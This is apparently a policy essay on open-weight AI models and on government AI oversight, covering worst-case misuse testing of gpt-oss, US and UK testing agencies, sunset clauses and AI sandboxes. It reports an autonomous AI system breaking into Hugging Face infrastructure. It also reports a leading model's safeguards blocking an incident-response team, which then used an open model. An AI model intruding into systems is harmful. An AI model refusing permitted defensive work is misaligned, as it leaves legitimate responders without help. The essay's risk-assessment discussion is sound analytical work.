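OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025, before it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Testing the models as built would not have shown how dangerous other people could make them after release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore made the most dangerous versions they could. They trained one for tasks related to biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another on hacking exercises that required breaking into a system.

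Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in biology and hacking. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether attackers could bring the larger model up to the High threshold and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even training with OpenAI's own advanced tools had not brought the model to the threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

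The tests were fairly demanding, because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. But the tests could cover only techniques OpenAI knew in 2025, and attackers can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

If every developer compares its model with existing open models, small increases in dangerous capability can also add up. Suppose developers could measure this capability on a single scale and all considered a 5% increase too small to matter. Fifteen such releases in a row would double the capability, although each had passed the test, and nobody could withdraw any of them. A fixed threshold prevents this, so OpenAI's question about the High threshold is the more important of the two.

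### Why the United States chose to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed three national policies in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The government could restrict publication, monitor open models and prepare to respond to specific risks, or accept or promote openness. NTIA focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". NTIA's fact sheet (2024) limits that advice to "currently available systems".

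The government chose to monitor, which let it restrict later models but not recall those already published. Monitoring therefore works only if officials recognize a danger before a developer releases a model that poses it. They get some warning because open models trail closed ones by several months. If a leading closed model shows a dangerous new ability, an open one will probably have it before long.

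A few months is little time to write a restriction and defend it in court. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If they do, a licensing rule could face a serious legal challenge. A government that relies on monitoring would benefit from preparing the rule in advance.

### Policy since 2024

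The United States still has no general restriction on publishing weights. In August 2026 the White House set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models that reportedly exempts open models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the risks. The exemption seems backward, because a company can correct a closed model after release, while a review before publication is the last chance to correct an open one. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

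American officials have been more willing to consider restricting Chinese open models, partly in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. By mid-October the government had not imposed a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

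In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance the two. Since most of the capable open models are Chinese, its decision may matter more than anything the United States does about its own developers.

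### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights value them partly because nobody can take them back. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, customers in other countries lost access because of an order from a government they had not elected. A ministry or hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it.

Companies can also refuse individual requests, sometimes wrongly. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team tried to investigate with a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work because, the company said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. AI companies could reduce this problem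 by relaxing restrictions for verified defenders, who would still need the companies' permission.

Open weights also let governments, universities and startups adapt AI to local languages and laws. An article in Just Security points out that most of them will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones. Open weights also let outside researchers examine how a model works instead of only asking it questions. In 2024, for example, Andrew Arditi and colleagues used open models to study what makes a model refuse a request. Their findings also helped other people remove safeguards, and Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about such models.

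Another argument for publishing weights is that it prevents a few companies from controlling AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The worry about concentration is reasonable, but the accusation about eliminating competitors goes too far, since Anthropic publicly opposed blanket bans on open models that same month (*Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, SiliconANGLE, 2026).

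These benefits last as long as the weights do. A scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model ten years later, and a university can keep using its adapted version after the original developer goes out of business. A ban would prevent these benefits, some permanently.

Still, withholding weights for now preserves the option of publishing them later. Waiting also has a drawback, because Hugging Face needed a capable open model in July, and one published in December would have been no use. A delay in one country would also leave other countries' models available. The Just Security article argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese ones.

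### Harm and defense so far

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers were combining software meant for authorized security testing with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to AI services. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

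The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no fundamentally new abilities. The attacks were easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. The agency said ordinary good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Many organizations neglect that practice, so preventable attacks can still do a lot of damage.

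This evidence suggests that today's open models have made a familiar problem worse but not unmanageable. We cannot tell from it how many attacks would have happened without open models, because the NCSC did not say how many attackers used them and how many bought stolen access. It is also weak evidence about biological weapons, because hacking victims can often restore their systems, while deaths from a biological attack are permanent.

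Defenders may also struggle to keep up. In September, the NCSC's David Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses were not yet reliable enough to work freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). As late as November 3, experts had not observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been increasing since September. This clear public warning came about two months after the increase began, and by then nobody could withdraw the open models that the attackers were using.

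## Can a government rebuild AI oversight after cutting it?

A government that monitors AI instead of restricting it, as the United States does with open weights, has to recognize a dangerous model before its developer releases it. This requires oversight capacity, which a government can lose much faster than it can rebuild. Two American research agencies that lost over half their staff took two to three years to refill the jobs, mostly with newcomers. Congress closed an advisory office in 1995 and has never reopened it.

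### What does oversight capacity consist of?

| Part | How a state can lose it | What rebuilding takes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Within months, if they resign or the government dismisses them | Two to three years to refill the jobs, longer to regain the experience |
| Access to models | Within days, if a developer or an official cuts it off | A new agreement, or a law that requires access |
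| Secure computing | At once if its budget ends, otherwise as equipment ages | Money, equipment and security approval |
| Legal powers | Through one vote or court ruling | A new law, then months or years of writing rules |
| Working relations with developers | When the people who know each other leave, or trust breaks down | Repeated dealings with the same people |

These times are rough judgments from a few cases, most of them unrelated to AI. Access is probably the easiest part to lose. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that even parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost access to a leading model in June 2026.

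OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists similar needs for the American agency that tests AI models, including permanent legal status, faster hiring, classified computing and secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, points out that running tests takes much less computing power than training a model. It is harder to get experts security clearances and to match the pay AI companies offer them, and faster hiring would not close that pay gap.

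Legal powers can also take years to become usable. A 2022 law required American companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, Khan notes, the government had still not decided which incidents they must report.

### An office that Congress never reopened

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the president's technical experts. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. By 1995 it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million ($37 million in 2019 dollars), according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

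That year Congress stopped funding the office, as part of a pledge to cut its own staff. Critics said that OTA worked too slowly for lawmakers and that some of its reports were biased. Their main argument was that it duplicated work other bodies did or could do. Supporters considered its reports balanced and authoritative.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. Members have introduced bills to restore the funding in nearly every Congress since 2001, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group. In 2019 the House of Representatives approved $6 million, about a sixth of the office's old budget adjusted for inflation, but the final law did not include the money.

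Congress did replace some of what it lost when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2002 it began assigning technology assessments to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. GAO had produced 16 by 2019, about one a year, while OTA had produced more than 30 documents a year. Many of OTA's documents were short papers, so these figures overstate the drop, but it was clearly large. In 2019, 24 years after OTA lost its funding, GAO opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

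Building up the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as a replacement also made it harder to argue for reopening the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). When Congress commissioned a study of its need for scientific advice, the reviewers did not evaluate that option, because Congress had spent years investing in GAO instead. People and institutions adapt to an agency's closure much as they adapt to a rule, and this can make either one hard to reverse.

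Restoring the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have been legally easy and fairly cheap, so its absence is mainly a political failure, or a political choice for those who thought it unnecessary. OTA's closure also shows that a statute doesn't protect an agency whose budget Congress can cut to zero.

### Two agencies that recovered most of their losses

The US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in September 2019. The Economic Research Service studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards research grants. Employees had about four months after the department announced the destination to decide whether to move, and more than half left.

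GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) measured what happened next. The table uses fiscal years, which end in September, except where it gives a month.

| Measure | Before the move | During the disruption | After hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff at ERS | 273 (2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 285 (June 2022) |
| Permanent staff at NIFA | 288 (2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 323 (June 2022) |
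| Economists at ERS | 165 (2018) | 131 (2019) | 168 (2021) |
| Median time for NIFA to fund a competitive grant | 205 days (2018 proposals) | 235 days (2019 proposals) | Shorter than in any of the previous five years (2020 proposals) |

The USDA's Economic Research Service (ERS) published half as many research reports and journal articles in 2020 as in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023). By the end of 2021 its output had largely recovered. The number of regular forecasts never fell, because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. A legal duty to report can therefore protect some of an agency's work through a crisis, though it leaves fewer resources for the rest.

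Headcount recovered faster than experience. The share of ERS staff who had worked there for more than two years fell from 84% before the move to 34% two years after it. At NIFA, the share fell from 82% to 21%. The agencies had also lost many of the managers they needed to choose new staff, which slowed hiring. Federal News Network reports that they had made 450 hires by May 2022 to reach a combined 650 workers.

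The department's stated aims were reasonable: to attract qualified staff, move closer to farmers and universities, and save money. It expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years, according to GAO. But its estimate assumed nobody would leave because of the move, even though its own briefing papers predicted ERS would lose 65% to 75% of its employees if it left the Washington area. A government that cuts an AI agency to save money could make the same mistake by counting the salaries it saves but not the cost of hiring and training replacements.

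Both agencies recovered because they kept their budgets and legal duties, while OTA lost its budget. Remote work also helped, since some new employees didn't have to live in Kansas City. But many former employees had already found other jobs. WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move* quotes an ERS economist and union official as saying the agency had lost "hundreds, if not thousands of staff years of expertise".

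An AI agency might find hiring harder, because its former staff can earn far more at AI companies. But knowledge of particular models goes out of date quickly, so a newcomer from one of those companies might be more useful than someone who spent ten years in government. Knowing how to run secure tests and whom to call at each developer probably stays useful for longer.

### The American AI center

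The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the standards agency NIST. By August 2024 the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and that November it published results from a joint test with its British counterpart. A government can thus set up a working AI testing body within about a year, at least if developers cooperate.

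In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the center would support American innovation. The change mainly redirected the center, whose focus areas by March 2026 included spreading American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST 2026).

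The center still tests models. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, which include evaluating risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. The center is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It took its newest name in 2026 because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) describes the new term as part of an effort to improve the technology's image.

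In 2026 the center gained access to more models but lost leaders and some of its independence. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. The center also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. All the agreements are voluntary, so a developer could stop cooperating without breaking a law.

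In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST became acting director. The center had no permanent head in November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, called it "tiny" and reported that other staff had left too. Its budget was $10 million a year, about the same as Congress had allowed in 2024 and less than a third of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

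The public also sees less of the center's work. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The center still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after the order, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. Officials may still learn from secret tests, and there are good reasons to hide details that would help attackers. But outside researchers can't check secret results, and voters can't tell whether the government has ignored a warning.

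In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

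The White House can make other departments share the staff and secret information the center needs, but it can also keep an inconvenient result quiet more easily than an independent agency could. The administration has already declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing program, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

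In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the center permanent by writing it into law and would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money each year.

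### The British institute

The United Kingdom also built its capacity quickly. A government taskforce started work in 2023 with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. By May 2024 the institute had published test results for five models.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that bias was being neglected.

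This change redirected the institute too, but there is little sign that it reduced the institute's capacity to study the most dangerous models. The institute still publishes technical work, including its comparison of hacking skills in open and closed models. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The United Kingdom thus spends far more on examining frontier models, although American companies build most of them.

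The institute is still vulnerable. It is part of a government department and no statute created it, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. Much of its access to unreleased models also depends on the goodwill of foreign companies.

### Why both sides need oversight capacity

People who want to wait for better evidence need somebody to collect it. In the OECD's forest example, waiting is worth 230 if officials learn what the forest contains and 190 if they don't, against 200 for converting it at once. Suppose officials who wait have only a chance q of finding out. Waiting is then worth

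190 + 40q.

Waiting is worth more than 200 only if q, the chance of learning what is there, is above 25%. Officials who have dismissed their biologists have only a 10% chance, so they would do better to stop waiting. Similarly, a government that postpones AI rules to learn more, and then cuts the staff who would do the research, accepts the drawbacks of waiting and gets little in return.

Regulators need the same people to test models. In Kaivanto's calculation, if a regulator's tests can't distinguish harmful models from harmless ones, the ratio it compares with its threshold is always 1. The regulator will then permit every model if its threshold is 9 and restrict every model if it is 0.1, so it can't be strict only where strictness is useful. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit would also stop adapting, because the regulator would have no new evidence for adjusting it.

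Governments sometimes have strong powers but no precise way to use them. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. There is no evidence that a shortage of testers caused this, but it shows how disruptive a broad order can be. By contrast, before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI fixed the weakness SecureBio had found in it, and nobody lost access.

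A government could buy some of its oversight capacity from private groups such as SecureBio. OpenAI favors certifying private assessors. Khan doubts that enough qualified ones exist, and notes that auditors have a conflict of interest when developers hire and pay them. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to organize. Private groups could still preserve some expertise while a government neglects its own, but somebody would have to fund them and developers would have to give them access.

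An agency full of AI experts might look for things to regulate, as opponents of regulation may fear, but a government without experts can still pass AI laws and is more likely to write bad ones. Supporters of "radical optionality" therefore want governments to build capacity before they decide how strictly to regulate.

### How soon could new powers take effect?

Even if Congress agreed on strong AI rules today, they would take some time to come into force. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to a December 2026 article in Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*.

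Full-speed development also takes 18 months in the AI Futures Project's main example. If Congress passed the act at the start of that period, most of the act would not take effect until the end. The example is deliberately fast, but OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in only 15 months.

Rebuilding takes time because officials have to write rules and hire people. Eighteen months would be quick compared with ERS and NIFA, which took longer even though they already had budgets and offices. Congress could shorten the wait by funding hiring and secure computing now, before it decides what powers the evaluators should have.

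OpenAI's proposal deals with slow government differently. Once the center had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the center could complete six evaluations a year and developers released ten models that needed one. Four would come out before the center had finished evaluating them. If the center lost half its staff and could complete only three evaluations, seven would. As Khan puts it, the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A later Congress could also make the requirement almost meaningless by cutting the center's budget, without repealing it.

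A deadline protects developers from the kind of delay that American reactor builders faced in the 1970s. Khan suggests giving the center enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it runs late, instead of allowing the model's release automatically. An extension would have to be short, because a competitor might release something better within three months.

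## Can AI rules be made temporary in practice?

A government that doubts an AI rule can make it easier to undo, for example by giving it an expiry date. Being able to undo a rule may also be a reason to act sooner, since early action looks better in Pindyck's model when society can recover more of a policy's cost. But legislatures routinely renew many temporary laws and sometimes let useful ones lapse by accident. Even when a rule expires, companies and customers don't get back what they lost while it was in force.

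### What can each device undo?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandatory review only requires officials to evaluate the law and report on it. A time-limited moratorium bans an activity for a fixed period, usually while scientists study it or lawmakers write lasting rules. A legislature can also let an agency change a threshold, such as the amount of computing power above which extra requirements apply to a model. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products under supervision while regulators relax or adapt the usual rules.

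| Device | What happens if nobody acts | What the country can get back | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Freedom from future compliance costs | Past compliance spending, firms that left |
| Mandatory review | The rule continues | Nothing, unless lawmakers act on the review | The same, plus costs until they act |
| Time-limited moratorium | The activity becomes legal again | Permission to resume | The delay, and any staff and suppliers who moved on |
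| Adjustable threshold | The threshold stays | Freedom for models the agency exempts | Products that developers shelved or weakened to stay below it |
| Regulatory sandbox | The trial ends and the usual rules apply | The chance to change a product or a rule before many people depend on it | Time spent on the trial, and any lasting harm during it |

How much compliance spending is sunk depends on what the money bought. A company that builds a laboratory to test its models can keep using the laboratory after the rule ends, but can't recover what it paid lawyers to fill in forms.

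Adjustable thresholds are the quickest of these devices to correct. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law. Under California's 2025 frontier-model law, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The European arrangement resembles the research guidelines that let American biologists resume work on recombinant DNA quickly. It also lets officials tighten a rule as easily as relax it, which may make it hard for companies to plan.

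### How often do temporary laws end?

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit newly recognized risks, because lawmakers have to decide again once they know more. Sofia Ranchordás made a similar case for innovative technologies in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She wants lawmakers to say in advance how they will evaluate a temporary law, since an expiry date alone gives them no new information.

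Data on how often legislatures renew temporary laws are patchy, but the better-known examples suggest that renewal is common. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Congress also extended a tax credit for business research 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature continues them. Since 1977, after several hundred reviews, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 others.

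Lawmakers ought to renew laws that work, so frequent renewal isn't necessarily a failure. The Texas process often changes an agency's duties even when the agency survives. Renewal is more worrying when lawmakers keep extending a law without making the decision they said they needed time for, as has happened with the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops.

Some sunset clauses do end laws. The American ban on many semiautomatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because supporters could not get it renewed. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed the votes to repeal it.

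### A useful law that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyberthreats with each other or the government. According to Computer Weekly, Congress gave the law a ten-year sunset clause so lawmakers could revisit and revise it. In July 2025, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the law had helped the sharing of threat information. The law had support from both parties, but it expired on September 30, 2025, just before the federal government shut down in a budget dispute.

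Congress revived the law on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, as Inside Privacy reports. It then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3 the president signed an extension to the end of September that also covered the earlier gaps, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This retroactive protection was little help to a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information, because its lawyers couldn't know it was coming. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another extension, to December 11, 2026.

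The damage seems to have been much smaller than some feared. During the first lapse, The Cipher Brief reported warnings that sharing between companies and the government could drop by up to 80%. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* describes a chilling effect on executives. But a year later Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Established members may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, so this experience doesn't show what a permanent lapse would do.

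Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about a government agency that happens to share the law's initials, CISA. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version included one, but the Senate version did not.

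The sunset clause has also failed to produce the review it was meant to encourage. Congress has let the law expire by accident and has renewed it routinely. Inside Privacy notes that the February extension changed only the date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says the law doesn't specifically address AI, and Daniel wants its definitions to cover distillation attacks.

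The Congressional Research Service notes that short extensions can give lawmakers time to see how a law interacts with newer ones, while longer extensions give companies more certainty. But in this case, tying the extensions to spending bills exposed the law to budget fights unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Do sandboxes help firms?

Sandboxes let regulators try out a rule on a few firms before applying it widely. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 for companies with new financial products, and more than 50 countries have since copied the idea.

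In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied how entering the British sandbox affected firms. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare changes in funding before and after entry with changes at firms that had not yet entered. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. For example, a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would have a 15% chance after entering. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

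This is good evidence that a sandbox can reduce one lasting harm from regulation, the loss of startups that cannot find investors because it is unclear how the rules will apply to them. But the regulator did not choose firms at random. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, since both groups met the regulator's standards, but a firm may apply just when it is ready to expand and would have raised more money anyway. Investors may also have diverted some of the capital from firms outside the sandbox.

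Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that regulatory sandboxes had some benefits for others besides the participants. However, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that only firms in a sandbox get free guidance directly from the regulator.

More funding also doesn't mean that customers were safer or that the rules improved. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports critics' concern that sandboxes make products look officially approved without addressing risks to the wider system. This concern matters more for general-purpose AI models than for a payment app, because a small trial may miss what happens when millions of people use the model.

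### AI sandboxes in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox or join one. Under the terms in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities cannot fine a firm for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The firm remains liable for any damage it does to others, and the authorities can suspend a test if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

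Most of these sandboxes don't exist yet. The Regulatory Review reports that only one of the 27 member states had one running in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline by a year, to August 2, 2027. The same amendments allow the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes much of the system as designed but not yet operational, and raises the concern that the system's openness to constant revision makes the law less stable.

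Spain is the exception. In April 2025 its digital ministry chose 12 high-risk AI systems for its AI sandbox, in fields such as employment, biometrics and medical devices (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). The ministry reports in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) that it received 44 applications and that 11 systems finished the program in June 2026. Participants learned what the AI Act required, adapted their systems and then checked whether the systems complied.

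The main result for regulators was a set of technical guides. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Spanish supervisory agency published them in December 2025, partway through the program. The guides should save later companies time and money. They are less useful for deciding whether the AI Act is too strict, because the program mainly helped firms comply with it. The program also included only 11 systems, too few to reveal much about rare harms. If a serious failure affects one system in 100, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 11 will have it.

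To make sandboxes useful beyond their participants, the AI Act requires authorities to publish annual reports, or summaries of them, with lessons learned and suggestions for changing the law. But the Commission can see the exit report on a particular system only if the provider agrees, and the report can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. A provider whose system performed badly has an obvious reason to refuse.

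Even detailed reports may be hard to combine if each country tests differently. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents free software for running comparable tests in different sandboxes. An early pilot led to an observable improvement in the tested system, but one pilot cannot show whether regulators will learn more. On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Marcelin warns that without consistent enforcement, firms may choose the least demanding country.

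### AI sandboxes in the United States

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to relax certain rules or penalties for a company for up to a year, with one possible extension. Public announcements through early 2026 named only a handful of participants. The first was ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for students. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions, after doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

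Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots before the legislature passed a law on them in 2025. The law requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and limits how they use personal data. So the state learned enough to write a narrow rule, although the research and consultation around the sandbox may have mattered as much as the trial. Utah's broader AI law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 before the office had much experience with trials.

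Texas began a larger program in January 2026. Companies can test systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses, but must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. It is too early to tell whether these reports will lead to any rule changes.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025, would let companies ask for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time, renewable up to a total of ten. After ten years, a company might have built its whole business around the exemption and have customers who would object to losing it. An exemption can become entrenched just as a rule can, so a sandbox needs a credible end. A narrower proposal would have financial regulators run supervised AI experiments.

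### A hard limit that moves with evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which came before the same authors' work on speed limits, makes a theoretical case for something like a sandbox. As in the speed-limit model, a firm that may know more than the regulator wants to go further with an irreversible technology, and the regulator looks for the best worst-case result.

The best policy is a one-time fee, then free experimentation up to a hard limit. Write L for the level of development, U(L) for the firm's expected benefit from reaching that level, and V(L) for society's expected benefit before counting the fee. Both are estimates from before the firm starts. The regulator sets the limit at the level that maximizes

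U(L) − U(0) + V(L),

and charges a fee of U(L) − U(0) at that level. The fee collects everything the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing on the way. If the government cares much more about harm than about revenue, the limit moves toward the level the regulator would choose on society's behalf.

A firm below the limit pays nothing extra for going further, so, as with the speed limit, it stops early only when society would want it to. A tax on each step could make the firm stop even when continuing would be better for society.

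The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which a firm is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would stop. Suppose the firm and society each gain 1 from the next step if the technology is safe, but the firm loses 1 and society loses 9 if it is harmful. The firm will go ahead if it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, while society should do so only if the chance is below 10%. If the firm estimates from its private tests that the chance is 30%, it will go ahead, and society can expect to lose 2.

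The limit also stops a firm whose tests indicate a 5% chance of harm, although society could expect to gain 0.5 from the next step. The regulator accepts this because it can't see the tests, and both firms would say they are confident.

Weak optimism is especially likely when disasters are rare and severe. Each step without an accident makes a developer slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to take another. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a limit on development, society's expected losses can grow indefinitely, even if the developer dislikes risk. A tax proportional to development may not prevent this, but one that rises steeply enough can.

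Like the speed limit, this limit should change as the regulator learns more. A developer's assurance that its model is safe isn't enough to raise it. If the regulator's own tests show nothing new by a certain date, the limit should stay, but a sunset clause would remove it. So for a limit on steps that nobody can undo, a deadline for the regulator to publish its evidence and reconsider seems better than automatic expiry.

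Real regulatory sandboxes only partly resemble this policy. They mostly restrict who can take part and for how long. Firms usually join them by choice, while the limit in the model binds the developer. The model also has no rival developers who could ignore the limit.

### Waiting out a rule

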